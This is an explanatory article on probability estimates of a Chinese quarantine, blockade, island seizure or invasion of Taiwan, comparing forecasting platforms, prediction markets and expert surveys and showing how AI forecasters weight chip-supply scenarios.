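# Probability estimates of a Taiwan conflict and their use in weighting AI scenarios

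## What is being estimated, and why AI forecasters need it

Probability estimates of a Taiwan conflict give the likelihood that China will use force or coercion against Taiwan by a given date. They come from forecasting websites, individual analysts and surveys of specialists. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) use them because the most advanced chips come mostly from Taiwan, and a war there could stop the supply.

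### Taiwan's status and the chip supply

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy across the Taiwan Strait from mainland China. Its elected leaders govern 23.3 million people on the main island and several smaller ones, including Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026). The dispute goes back to the Chinese Civil War. In 1949 the Communists founded the People's Republic of China on the mainland, and the defeated Nationalist government retreated to Taiwan. The People's Republic has never ruled the island but claims it as an inalienable part of China. China's leader, Xi Jinping, wants "reunification" by 2049, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan*. Xi says he will strive to achieve it peacefully, but he has also declared that China "will never promise to renounce the use of force".

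The United States switched its recognition to the People's Republic in 1979 and has dealt with Taiwan unofficially ever since. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of the same year, it sells Taiwan arms and maintains the capacity to resist an attack on the island, but the act does not oblige it to fight. This policy is usually called strategic ambiguity, and President Donald Trump has kept to it. When reporters asked him in May 2026 whether he would defend Taiwan, he answered, "There's only one person that knows that", and added that he had refused to tell Xi Jinping either. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) treats the remark as casting new doubt on a commitment many people had thought was implied, but argues that Trump's words about Taiwan have not so far changed policy. In November, *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (Wu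 and Lai, 2026) still described the official position as ambiguous. Two days later, Xi warned Trump in Shenzhen that the United States must "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). A forecaster therefore has to treat both the American response and Beijing's guess about it as uncertain.

A Taiwan conflict matters to AI forecasts because it could disrupt the supply of chips. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* estimates that factories in Taiwan make about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which AI needs. Forecasts of AI progress usually assume that compute, the processing power available to train and run models, will keep growing, and most of that growth has to come from those factories. A forecaster who extends the trend without considering the risk to Taiwan is in effect assigning a serious conflict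 a probability of zero.

### Four forms of conflict

In a **quarantine**, China's coast guard or other law-enforcement bodies inspect, divert or turn back traffic to Taiwan, without a declared military siege. In a scenario from CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Beijing announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" and gives shipping companies 48 hours' notice. Every cargo ship and tanker bound for Taiwan must file a declaration with the Chinese authorities, and Chinese crews may board those that do not comply. In the milder version, the operation concentrates on one main port and begins to wind down after about a week. Threats of fines and lost market access might be enough to secure most of the compliance. CSIS expects that other countries would not see a quarantine as an act of war, and China could reverse it more easily than a blockade.

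It is hard to say exactly when a quarantine begins. On June 1, 2026, China's coast guard announced "law enforcement patrols" in waters east of Taiwan, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Quasi Quarantine Operations Held East of Taiwan* warns that such operations, if they become normal, could support a later attempt to isolate the island. A patrol alone does not meet the definition above, but it would once the crews began turning ships back. Whoever writes a forecast question has to decide how many ships the crews must turn back, and for how long, before the patrol counts as a quarantine.

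A **blockade** is a military operation in which China's armed forces cut off sea and air traffic to Taiwan, possibly with missile strikes and mines. Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, so the pressure could build quickly. In *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, Lin, Hart and colleagues describe three versions. The one they find most plausible opens with missile strikes, pauses after a week to invite negotiations, and can last for months. In a milder version, submarines covertly mine the entrances to the main ports. The mildest uses neither strikes nor mines. In both milder versions, Beijing announces "special law enforcement operations", so a blockade has to be distinguished from a quarantine by whether the military leads it, rather than by what China calls it.

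An **offshore-island seizure** means that China takes a small island that Taiwan governs without attacking the main island. The Asia Society's *Taiwan Strait Crises* lists the possible targets as Kinmen, Matsu and the Wuchiu Islands, just off the Chinese coast; Penghu, in the strait; and Pratas and Itu Aba, in the South China Sea. The Asia Society considers a seizure more likely in the short term than an invasion or an all-out blockade, and far less risky for China. A seizure would leave the chip factories on the main island intact.

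An **invasion** is an attempt to land troops and take control of the main island. The Congressional Research Service's defense briefing *Taiwan* (2025) describes this as the riskiest and most challenging campaign for China's military. The strait is roughly 70 nautical miles wide at its narrowest and dangerous to cross at certain times of year, and Taiwan has a densely populated coast and mountains. An invading force would have to win control of the air and sea, break through the coastal defenses, and hold and supply a beachhead.

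Others divide the possibilities differently. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) summarizes the four scenarios that the US Defense Department set out in December 2025. One is a campaign of precision strikes on Taiwan's defenses and leaders, which fits none of the four forms above unless a blockade or a landing accompanies it. The Pentagon has no separate scenario for offshore islands and counts limited island seizures as part of a blockade. Anyone comparing two estimates has to check for such mismatches before interpreting the difference between them.

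The forms of conflict can also overlap, so forecasters can't simply add their probabilities. China could pair a blockade with the seizure of Kinmen or Pratas, as Lin and colleagues point out, or escalate to an invasion if Taiwan held out. If a forecaster gives a blockade 10%, an invasion 5%, and both together 3%, the chance of at least one is 10 + 5 − 3 = 12%, not 15%. Forecasters can avoid this double counting by classifying each possible course of events by the most severe form it reaches, so that a blockade that ends in a landing counts once, as an invasion.

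### Why the form and the deadline have to be named

The probability of a Taiwan conflict can be estimated only once the event and the time window are defined. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) collects public predictions that differ on both. In 2021 the US admiral Phil Davidson called the threat of an invasion attempt "manifest" within six years, while Taiwan's defense minister said that China would have the *capability* to invade by 2025. In 2022 the scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro put the chance of "some sort of use of force" within five years at 100%. In 2023 Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, put the chance of an invasion within ten years above 50%, and the US general Mike Minihan wrote that he had a gut feeling America would be at war with China in 2025.

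These five warnings concern different events and different dates, so averaging them would be meaningless. Mastro would be right and Pottinger wrong if China fired on a Taiwanese patrol boat and then did nothing more for a decade. The defense minister's statement could be true even if China never attacks.

The effect of the form of conflict on estimates is clearest when the same people assess two forms over the same period. In 2022, CSIS asked 64 China specialists about the following ten years. Of these, 52% thought it likely or very likely that China would use force short of invasion, and 8% thought so of an invasion. These figures are shares of experts, not probabilities, and the survey did not define "likely" numerically.

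The deadline has a similar effect on the estimate. A 3% chance of conflict in the next year and a 26% chance in the next ten years can follow from the same view of the danger.

### Forecasts, scenarios and weights

A complete forecast states an event, a probability and a deadline. Forecasting platforms add resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer is "yes" or "no". A scenario is a plausible course of events, and its author need not think it probable. Military planners write detailed scenarios for unlikely futures because the stakes are high. For example, CSIS worked out how the quarantine with 48 hours' notice might unfold but did not assign it a probability.

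Readers easily confuse how believable a scenario is with how probable it is. Each added detail, such as the port, the week or the wording of the announcement, makes the story more vivid and easier to believe, but can only lower the probability that events will follow that exact course. A well-told invasion scenario is therefore not evidence that an invasion is likely.

To use scenarios in a forecast, someone has to give each of them a weight. A scenario weight is the probability given to one scenario in a set whose probabilities add up to 100%. The scenarios in the set must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen. With invented numbers, an AI forecaster looking five years ahead might write:

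- 88% for no serious interruption of Taiwan's chip exports, which includes peace, patrols and the loss of a small island
- 8% for a conflict that interrupts exports briefly
- 4% for a conflict that stops them for a year or more

If the forecaster expects the world's supply of new AI chips over the period to be 100 units in the first case, 90 in the second and 30 in the third, the weighted average is 88 + 7.2 + 1.2, or about 96 units. That average is close to the peaceful case but matches none of the three cases, which is a good reason to report the weights alongside it.

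The forecaster would normally calculate the 4% using a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened. They might put the chance of an invasion or full blockade within five years at 5%, and the chance of a year-long stop to exports given such a conflict at 80%. Multiplying these gives 4%. It helps to argue about the two numbers separately, because estimating the first requires knowledge of Chinese politics and the second of shipping and factories.

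The chance that the United States would intervene also depends on the type of conflict, so a single estimate would hide the differences. Experts surveyed by CSIS were more skeptical that the United States and its allies would intervene militarily in a quarantine than in a blockade or an invasion. Only 13% of the US experts and 9% of those from Taiwan felt "completely confident" that American forces would defend the island against a quarantine.

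### Calibration, base rates and yearly risk

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. About one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen. Judging calibration takes a long record of forecasts, so a single outcome is weak evidence. If a forecaster gives an invasion of Taiwan a 14% chance, whether it happens won't prove them right or wrong.

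A base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, is a poor starting estimate for a Taiwan conflict, though it is often a good one for other questions. None of the studies that von Sydow reviewed tried to establish a base rate, and he acknowledges that the event may be too unprecedented for any method based on historical data. China has not attempted a landing on the main island in the 77 years since 1949, but that does not make the risk zero. China's military was incapable of an invasion for most of that period and may not be now, so the early decades are weak evidence about the next one. A forecaster can widen the class to all territorial wars, or to every occasion on which China has used force, but each choice will give a different rate.

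Since published estimates have different deadlines, comparing them requires a common unit. The usual one is the yearly risk: the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Call it *h*, and suppose that it stays the same every year. The chance of getting through one year without a conflict is 1 − *h*. Getting through *T* years means getting through each of them in turn, which has a chance of (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The chance of a conflict at some point in the *T* years is whatever remains:

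P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Rearranging the formula gives the yearly risk implied by a published estimate: h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). For an estimate of 14% over five years, the chance of no conflict is 0.86, and the fifth root of 0.86 is about 0.970, so the yearly risk is about 3%. At the same yearly risk, the probability of conflict is 1 − 0.86², or 26%, over ten years and 1 − 0.86³, or 36%, over fifteen. Doubling and tripling the 14% would give 28% and 42%. The error grows with the horizon because multiplication counts again the futures in which the conflict has already happened.

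The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful for Taiwan, because China's forces are growing, leaders change, and Taiwan elects a new president in January 2028. Suppose the yearly risk instead runs 1%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 6.7%. The five-year total is still 14%, but the ten-year total is 39% if the risk then stays at 6.7% a year and only 18% if it drops back to 1%. A five-year estimate of 14% is consistent with both of these totals and with the 26% that a constant rate gives.

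A second estimate from the same forecasters, for the same event with a later deadline, gives more information about how they expect the risk to change over time. If they gave 14% for five years and 30% for ten, the implied chance of a conflict in the second five years, given none in the first, would be 1 − 0.70/0.86, or about 19%. That is roughly 4% a year, compared with 3% in the first five years, so these forecasters would expect the danger to rise.

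## Reading the numbers from forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Public forecasts of a Taiwan conflict range from 1% to 70%. Much of that spread comes from forecasts covering different events and deadlines, and some from how each platform collects its numbers.

### The platforms and their figures

Members of a forecasting platform enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy. The main Taiwan question on the platform Metaculus is *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, written by the user casens (2022). Metaculus has a separate question on blockades, *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023). Questions on two other platforms have shorter deadlines and cover different events: Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2025) and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will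 the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island*. Sentinel, a small forecasting group, publishes a newsletter on global risks, written by Sempere (2026), that gives a central estimate and the range among its forecasters.

On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people usually read a price of 13 cents as a 13% chance. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold uses play money. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* copies its outcome from Metaculus. Several websites republish Polymarket's prices, including Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* and the data explorer Struct. Octagon's *Will the US issue a Level 4 travel advisory for Taiwan?* (2026) lists prices for a Kalshi contract on that US travel warning.

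| Platform | Event | Deadline | Probability | Date of figure | Participants or money traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, casens | Full-scale invasion | Before 2028 | 10% | Nov 17, 2025 | 886 forecasters |
| Metaculus | Full-scale invasion | Before 2030; before 2035 | 30%; 41% | 2025, before October | not shown |
| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade | Before 2030; before 2035 | 40%; 70% | Nov 2025 | 90 forecasters |
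| Polymarket, from Orrery | Offensive to control any inhabited part of Taiwan | End of 2027 | 13% | July 29, 2026 | $2.3 million |
| Polymarket, from Struct | The same | End of 2026 | 6% | June 2026 | $73.1 million |
| Polymarket, from Struct | Blockade of at least 24 hours | End of 2026 | about 9% | Late May 2026 | 34 traders, $546 |
| Polymarket, from Struct | Military clash | End of 2026 | 9% | June 2026 | $2.1 million |
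| Kalshi, from Octagon | US "Do Not Travel" advisory for Taiwan | Before 2028; before 2030 | 38%; 51% | April 27, 2026 | $19,316; $16,216 |
| Manifold | Full-scale invasion | Before 2030 | 35% | By April 2026 | about 1,000 traders, play money |
| Good Judgment Open | Confrontation that kills two or more | Before Oct 1, 2026 | 16% | Jan 2026 | not shown |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island | Six months | 1% (reported) | Nov 2025 | not shown |
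| Sentinel, quoted on Manifold | Attempt to invade | By 2030 | 43% (range 20–70%) | March 2025 | not shown |

These figures are between four and 21 months old, so anyone using one should look up its current value first. In October, after all the prices in the table were recorded, The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reported that US officials considered an invasion before 2028 unlikely, partly because of delays in China's military and partly because Beijing was waiting for the result of Taiwan's 2028 election.

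### What would count as a "yes"

Metaculus defines an invasion of Taiwan more strictly than Polymarket does. According to a Manifold comment that quotes its rule, Metaculus requires China to have deployed at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan for the purpose of putting the main island under its rule. Polymarket's contract pays if China begins a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion" of Taiwan, according to Orrery. An offensive against any inhabited island counts, whether or not it succeeds and however many troops it involves.

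The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question covers an invasion, a blockade or an attack on the main island by China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army. It therefore includes missile strikes without a landing but leaves out the small islands. Good Judgment Open's question requires two deaths in total across both sides among soldiers, militia or law enforcement officers, so a collision between coast guard ships could be enough.

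Polymarket's blockade contract has the most detailed rules. According to Struct's copy of them, the contract resolves Yes only if China uses force or the threat of it to stop normal foreign commercial traffic at the main island's ports or airports for at least 24 hours. The rules exclude drills that turn no ships away, customs delays without physical interception, the inspection of a single ship, and incidents confined to small islands. A strictly enforced coast guard quarantine could qualify, because the rules don't require China's navy to carry out the blockade.

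Applying the rules to a few invented events makes the differences easier to see. Some of the answers require judgment, because none of the rules covers every case.

| Event | Metaculus invasion | Polymarket invasion | RAND | Good Judgment Open | Polymarket blockade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 troops land on the main island | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, almost certainly | Yes, if traffic stops for a day |
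| China takes Kinmen and nobody dies | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| The navy closes the main ports for a week without firing | No | Probably not | Yes | No | Yes |
| Missiles hit air bases on the main island, with no landing | No | Only if the aim is control | Yes | Yes, if two of the forces die | Only if traffic stops for a day |
| The coast guard turns back most cargo ships for three days | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
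| A coast guard collision kills two officers | No | No | No | Yes | No |

For a forecast about chips, the seizure of Kinmen matters most. Polymarket's invasion contract would pay out in full, but every chip factory on the main island would keep running. Someone who reads the 13% as the chance of losing those factories is therefore counting a form of conflict that many specialists consider more likely than a landing. The 24-hour blockade contract has a similar problem, since closing the ports for a day would barely affect the year's supply of chips.

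Kalshi's contract is further removed from the event. Under the terms in Kalshi's *TRAVELWARNING*, it pays if the US State Department issues, updates or reaffirms a Level 4 "Do Not Travel" advisory for the whole of Taiwan. The department might issue one because it expects an attack that never happens, or for a reason unrelated to China. In March 2020, for example, it told Americans to avoid all international travel because of COVID-19. It might also keep the advisory at a lower level during a short Chinese quarantine of the island. The 38% is therefore a forecast of what American officials will do, and converting it into a probability of conflict would require estimates of how likely an advisory is with a conflict and without one.

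The markets also differ in who decides the outcome. Polymarket's invasion contract relies on official confirmation by China, Taiwan, the United Nations or a permanent member of the Security Council, or on a consensus of credible reporting. If the answer is still disputed, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote to settle it, according to Orrery. Manifold's market follows another platform's decision. Several of its traders asked whether a successful blockade or a landing on Kinmen would count, and one complained that the uncertainty made it hard to work out a fair price.

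In Metaculus's invasion question, "2028" means before January 1, 2028. This is easy to misread because the title uses "by the following years", which could also mean by the end of 2028. Metaculus closed the "2025" part of the question as a "no" on January 1, 2025, which would have been a year early if the deadline had been the end of 2025. The forecasts also fit a January 1 deadline. In mid-November 2025, the figure for "2026" was 0.4%, which is reasonable for the remaining six weeks but strangely low for the next thirteen months if the same people gave 10% for "2028". The title of the blockade question uses "before", so its deadlines are clear.

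### How the forecasts have moved

Concern about a war over Taiwan grew over the decade to 2023. Von Sydow found that forecasts published from 2013 onward supported the impression that the risk was rising, although forecasters still rated the overall risk as low. In December 2024, Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030 and a 35% chance before 2035. Both figures were unchanged just after the new year and rose to 30% and 41% later in 2025.

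American policy is a plausible cause of that rise. Around the time Sentinel published its 43% estimate, several traders on Manifold wrote that Washington was appeasing Russia over Ukraine and so encouraging China to try something similar. Nobody has tested their explanation.

The Metaculus forecast for an invasion before 2028 then fell sharply. It was 20% when the 2030 figure stood at 30%, but on casens' question it was 12% in late October 2025 and 10% by mid-November. Some decline is automatic, because each month without an invasion leaves less time for one. But even if the 20% dated from the start of 2025, a constant yearly risk would have left it at about 15% in November, so the forecasters must also have lowered their estimate of the risk.

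The cause of the fall is harder to identify. Metaculus lets members propose and vote on "key factors", and the three most popular in November were China's new landing barges, Xi Jinping's reelection as party leader and Taiwanese domestic politics. Members had marked all three as increasing the likelihood of an invasion, so they can't explain a fall. President Trump said in October that China did not want to invade, which fits the timing, but there was also news in the same weeks of invasion drills and a diplomatic crisis between China and Japan.

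Polymarket's prices followed a similar course in 2026. The contract on an invasion by the end of that year was at 10.8 cents in mid-March, according to PolyPulse's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?*. It was at 7 cents by April 24, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?*, and fell to 6 cents in June. If the yearly risk had stayed constant, the price would have fallen only to about 9.3 cents by late April, so the passage of time accounts for about 1.5 cents of the 3.8-cent drop. US intelligence agencies judged in March that China was unlikely to attempt an invasion by 2027, which could explain part of the rest.

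Commentators often offer explanations for much smaller movements. Miller (2026), in *U.S. Military Engagement*, linked a rise from 2% to 2.5% in the end-of-June contract to reports that the war with Iran had used up American munitions. The argument is reasonable, since a United States short of missiles might be less able to deter China. But a half-cent rise is too small to show that traders believed it, and the much larger end-of-year contract had just fallen by more than a cent in a week.

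Metaculus has also asked how the chance of an invasion depends on whether China renounces the use of force. In *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?*, 19 forecasters put the chance at 41% if China does not renounce force and 10% if it does. The gap reflects more than the effect of the announcement, because a government willing to make that promise would probably differ from the present one in other ways, which the forecasters would also be taking into account.

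### Comparing the yearly risks

Converting each forecast to a yearly risk with the formula given earlier adjusts for their different deadlines. In the formula, the time left runs from the date of the forecast to its deadline.

| Forecast | Time left | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, any attack or blockade, 1% | 6 months | 2% |
| Metaculus, invasion before 2026, 0.4% | 6 weeks | 3% |
| Metaculus, invasion before 2028, 10% | 2.1 years | 5% |
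| Polymarket, offensive by end of 2027, 13% | 1.4 years | 9% |
| Manifold, invasion before 2030, 35% | 3.7 years | 11% |
| Sentinel, invasion attempt by 2030, 43% | 4.8 years | 11% |
| Metaculus, blockade before 2030, 40% | 4.2 years | 11.5% |
| Good Judgment Open, two deaths, 16% | 8.5 months | 22% |

Good Judgment Open has the highest rate because its question has the lowest threshold, two deaths. The other rows are harder to reconcile. RAND's question covers more kinds of attack than any of them, yet it has the lowest yearly risk. Its 1% chance in six months gives 1 − 0.99², or about 2% a year. The Metaculus blockade forecast from October 2025 gives 1 − 0.60^(1/4.2), or 11.5%, nearly six times as much for what looks like a narrower event. Rounding makes little difference, since a true forecast anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5% would give a yearly risk between 1% and 3%.

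Different definitions are very unlikely to explain the gap. The only difference that could explain it is that RAND's wording names China's armed forces, so a blockade by the coast guard alone might count on Metaculus and not for RAND. To bring 11.5% down to 2%, coast guard blockades would have to account for more than four-fifths of the Metaculus probability, but the forecasters were told to imagine a "full-scale blockade".

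The gap could also reflect timing. RAND's figure covers only the six months after November 2025, so both forecasts could be right if the risk is low now and grows quickly. For example, yearly risks of 2% in 2026, 8% in 2027, 16% in 2028 and 21% in 2029 combine to about 40%. Some increase is plausible, since US officials expect China to wait for the outcome of Taiwan's 2028 election. But the same Metaculus forecast rises from 40% before 2030 to 70% before 2035, which implies a risk of about 13% a year in between. This makes the timing explanation harder to accept, because the yearly risk would have to climb tenfold in three years and then drop by more than a third.

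The invasion forecasts show the opposite pattern, with the danger peaking early and then declining. In 2025, Metaculus showed a 5% chance of an invasion before 2026, 20% before 2028, 30% before 2030 and 41% before 2035. The yearly risk works out at 8% for 2026 and 2027, 6.5% for 2028 and 2029, and 3.4% for 2030 to 2034. The forecasters may have been influenced by the attention given to 2027, but they were not assuming a steep rise at the end of the decade.

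Most of the difference between the Metaculus and RAND estimates disappears when both groups forecast the near future, so it probably doesn't arise mainly because Metaculus forecasters are more worried. The 0.4% in the table comes from a Metaculus crowd looking only a few weeks ahead, and it implies roughly 3% a year for an invasion. That is somewhat higher than RAND's 2%, especially since RAND's figure includes blockades, but it is far below 11.5%.

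Few people contribute to the blockade forecast, and they seem to revise it rarely. Between late October and mid-November 2025, the number of forecasters rose from 88 to 90, and the two probabilities stayed at 40% and 70%. In the same weeks the invasion forecast, with almost ten times as many participants, fell from 12% to 10%. The blockade question had received five comments in two and a half years, compared with 378 for the invasion question. Some of the forecasters behind the 40% may have entered their estimates in 2023 and never revisited them.

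The scoring gives members little reason to return to their forecasts. A member who corrects a forecast for 2030 has to wait more than four years to learn whether it was good, and a forecast for 2035 can't be judged until then. RAND's forecasters get an answer within six months and can then try again. Their 1% may still be wrong, but they have a better chance of noticing if their forecasts are habitually too high or too low.

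The small number of forecasters and the age of the forecasts therefore explain more of the gap than the definitions do. An expected rise in the danger may explain some of the rest. The 40% deserves little weight as an independent estimate. RAND's 2% a year is better supported for the period it covers, but extending it to 2030 assumes that the next few years will be as safe as the next six months.

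Manifold's traders bet on the same event under the same rules as the Metaculus forecasters, so comparing the two gives a cleaner view of how crowds differ. In early 2026, the traders put the probability of the event happening before 2030 at 35%. By then, the Metaculus figure for 2028 had halved. Three AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 10–15% in a Manifold comment and suggested that traders were confusing a major crisis over Taiwan with a full-scale invasion. Estimates from Sentinel's forecasters ranged from 20% to 70%, which corresponds to a yearly risk of about 5% to 22%. This spread is wider than the differences between most of the platforms, but it isn't visible in the central estimate of 43%.

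### Why a market price is not a plain probability

Betting real money should discourage careless forecasts, and a trader who finds a wrong price can profit by correcting it. But when an event is unlikely and its deadline is distant, the profit is often too small to justify the effort.

Suppose a trader is sure that the true chance of a Chinese offensive by the end of 2027 is 5%. On July 29, 2026, the "yes" share cost 13 cents and the "no" share about 87. By the trader's estimate, a "no" share has a 95% chance of paying $1, so the expected profit is 8 cents on 87, or 9.2%. The money is locked up for 1.42 years, which makes the return about 6.4% a year. If a savings account pays 4%, the trader gains an extra 2.4% a year in exchange for a 5% chance of losing the whole stake. Many people would turn down that trade and leave the price uncorrected.

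The same arithmetic gives the range of prices that traders have no reason to correct. At 4% interest, a dollar grows to $1.057 by the deadline, so a "no" share worth 95 cents on average at the end is worth 0.95/1.057, or 90 cents, today. Traders who believe the probability is 5% will stop buying "no" at that price, leaving "yes" at 10 cents. They will also pay no more than 0.05/1.057, or 4.7 cents, for "yes". Any price from about 5 to 10 cents is therefore compatible with a true probability of 5%. An exchange can narrow this range by paying interest on traders' locked-up money.

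Within that band, prices for unlikely disasters probably tend toward the top. Some people buy "yes" for the excitement of a small stake with a large payout, and a company with business in Taiwan might buy it as insurance. People who think the price is too high have to put up far more money to bet against them. Each dollar spent on "yes" takes $6.70 on "no" to match at a price of 13 cents, and $49 at 2 cents.

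But this can't account for the whole price. In June 2026 the end-of-year contract traded at 6 cents with about six and a half months left. Anyone who believed the true chance was 1% could have bought "no" at 94 cents for an attractive expected return of about 10% a year, and the contract had enough trading to absorb large bets. Either few traders were that confident, or traders wanted a high return to cover other risks, such as a disputed outcome.

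Comparing two contracts with the same deadline shows the distortion more clearly. In June, Struct showed a 6% chance of an offensive against Taiwan by the end of 2026 and a 9% chance of a "military clash". According to the rules that Struct reproduces, a clash needs only an exchange of fire or another use of force between the two militaries, though warning shots don't count. Almost any invasion would include one, so only about 3 percentage points are left for all clashes short of invasion, such as a firefight at sea or a missile strike. Specialists surveyed by CSIS thought force short of invasion was much more likely than an invasion. If they are right, at least one of the prices is wrong. The invasion contract had drawn about 35 times as much money, much of it perhaps from people attracted by the headline, and its price is the more likely of the two to be too high.

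Thin trading adds random errors to market prices. The blockade contract for the end of 2026 had 34 traders and $546 of trades when its price was about 9 cents, and many of the trades that Struct lists were for less than $3. Struct recorded 2,707 traders on an earlier contract with the same rules and a June deadline, so the interest was in the nearer date. The 9% is barely a forecast, because someone with a few hundred dollars could have changed it.

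On Kalshi, the implied chance of a "Do Not Travel" advisory before 2028 jumped from 27% to 60% on April 20, 2026, and fell back to 36% three days later. Octagon found no news to explain either move. People had traded only about $19,000 in total on that deadline, so one or two impatient buyers may have caused the jump. A price recorded just after the jump would have been more than double the price just before it, with no known change in the danger.

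A large total trading volume doesn't guarantee that a price is hard to move, because most of the trading may have happened months ago. Value The Markets' *U.S. Missile Usage in Iran Raises Odds for China Invading Taiwan* estimated that $9,148 would shift Polymarket's June 2026 invasion contract by 5 percentage points, when recent trading totaled $495. By that June, the same contract had a total volume of $11.3 million. The contract for the end of 2027 had a total volume of $2.3 million at the end of July, but only $16,400 of that came in the previous 24 hours. The money available near the current price and the gap between the best offers to buy and sell better indicate how easily the price will move. That gap was 1 cent on the 2027 contract, or about 8% of a 13-cent price.

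The risk of not being paid may push the price down. A war over Taiwan that drew in the United States could disrupt banks, exchanges and cryptocurrency markets, so the holder of a winning "yes" share might be paid late or not at all. Traders who worry about this will offer less than the true probability. This effect is probably weaker than those that raise the price, since most of the events that satisfy Polymarket's rules, such as the capture of a small island, would leave the exchange working normally. On balance, the 13% is more likely too high than too low as an estimate of the chance of an invasion of the main island by the end of 2027.

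## Reading expert surveys

Expert surveys collect the opinions of people who study China, defense or world politics for a living, so they are a useful check on the forecasting platforms. They are also easier to misread, because most respondents choose among words such as "possible" and "unlikely" instead of giving percentages, and nobody scores their answers afterward.

### The surveys and their results

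The two most detailed surveys come from CSIS, which polled 64 specialists on China and Taiwan in 2022. For the second, in late 2023, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024) questioned experts from the United States and Taiwan, with help from the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a Taiwanese think tank. Von Sydow also reports a 2023 poll of American scholars of international relations.

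Three other American think tanks have published newer results. *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?* (Kavanagh, 2025) analyzes a survey by Defense Priorities, which favors a more restrained US foreign policy. *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025) presents the Council on Foreign Relations' yearly survey, and *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) presents the Atlantic Council's.

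| Survey | When | Who answered | Event and period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Aug 10–Sep 8, 2022 | 64 specialists | Amphibious invasion within ten years | 63% "possible", 27% "unlikely", 8% "likely" |
| CSIS | The same | The same | Force short of invasion within ten years | 44% "possible", 30% "likely", 22% "very likely" |
| Scholars' poll, from von Sydow | 2023 | About 360 scholars | Use of force within a year | Median probability 10–19%; 6% said yes |
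| Lin and colleagues | Nov 28–Dec 15, 2023 | 52 US and 35 Taiwanese experts | China's current ability to invade | 27% of US and 17% of Taiwanese experts agreed |
| Kavanagh | Early 2025 | 51 of 162 specialists | Invasion within five years | About 85% unlikely; nobody "very likely" |
| Stares | Nov 2025 | About 620 of 15,000 people | Severe cross-strait crisis in 2026 | "Moderate" likelihood |
| Aylward and colleagues | Nov–Dec 2025 | 447 people from 72 countries | Attempt to take Taiwan by force within ten years | 70% agreed, 21% of them all strongly |

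Most of the Atlantic Council's respondents expect China to try to take Taiwan by force, while most of Defense Priorities' respondents consider an invasion unlikely. The wording of the questions explains part of the difference. The Atlantic Council asked about ten years rather than five, and some of its respondents may have counted a blockade as an attempt to take Taiwan by force.

The respondents also have different backgrounds. Defense Priorities found its specialists through testimony to a congressional commission on China, journal articles, and the Asia programs of think tanks and universities. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) surveyed strategists and "foresight practitioners" from the council's own network, many of whom probably don't specialize in Taiwan. Its respondents included 231 US citizens, but only two citizens of Taiwan and one of China.

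Only about 4% of the people on the Council on Foreign Relations' list chose to respond, and those most worried about conflict may have been the most likely to do so. The choice of whom to invite can matter just as much. In the 2022 CSIS survey, none of the 28 former senior US officials thought an invasion likely, while about 17% of the other 36 experts thought it likely or very likely. CSIS could have moved the overall figure anywhere between 0% and about 17% by changing the mix of officials and other experts.

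### "Possible" and "probable"

The commonest answer to CSIS's invasion question, "possible", is also the least informative. An event with a 1% chance is possible, and so is one with a 60% chance. A headline could truthfully say that 72% of the experts considered an invasion at least possible, and many readers would conclude that most experts expect one. In fact, 8% chose "likely" and one person chose "very likely", which makes about 9% together. (Von Sydow gives 8% for the two answers combined, but the figures that CSIS published for its subgroups add up to 9%.)

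Two readers can get very different probabilities from the same answers. If one takes "unlikely" to mean 3%, "possible" 10%, "likely" 60% and "very likely" 90%, the average across the 64 experts is about 13% over ten years. If the other takes the same words to mean 15%, 40%, 75% and 95%, the average is 36%. Assuming a constant rate, these averages correspond to yearly risks of 1.4% and 4.4%. Both readings are plausible, and CSIS gave the experts no numbers for the words.

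The choice of options also affects the results. Defense Priorities' *Expert Survey* offered four answers on whether an invasion was likely (very likely, somewhat likely, somewhat unlikely and very unlikely), with no middle option. About 85% of respondents chose one of the two "unlikely" answers, compared with 27% who answered "unlikely" in the CSIS survey. This gap is weak evidence that experts became far less worried between 2022 and 2025, because many of the people who told CSIS that an invasion was "possible" would presumably have called it "somewhat unlikely" if they had been forced to take a side. About 91% of the CSIS experts did not call an invasion likely, which is close to the later 85%.

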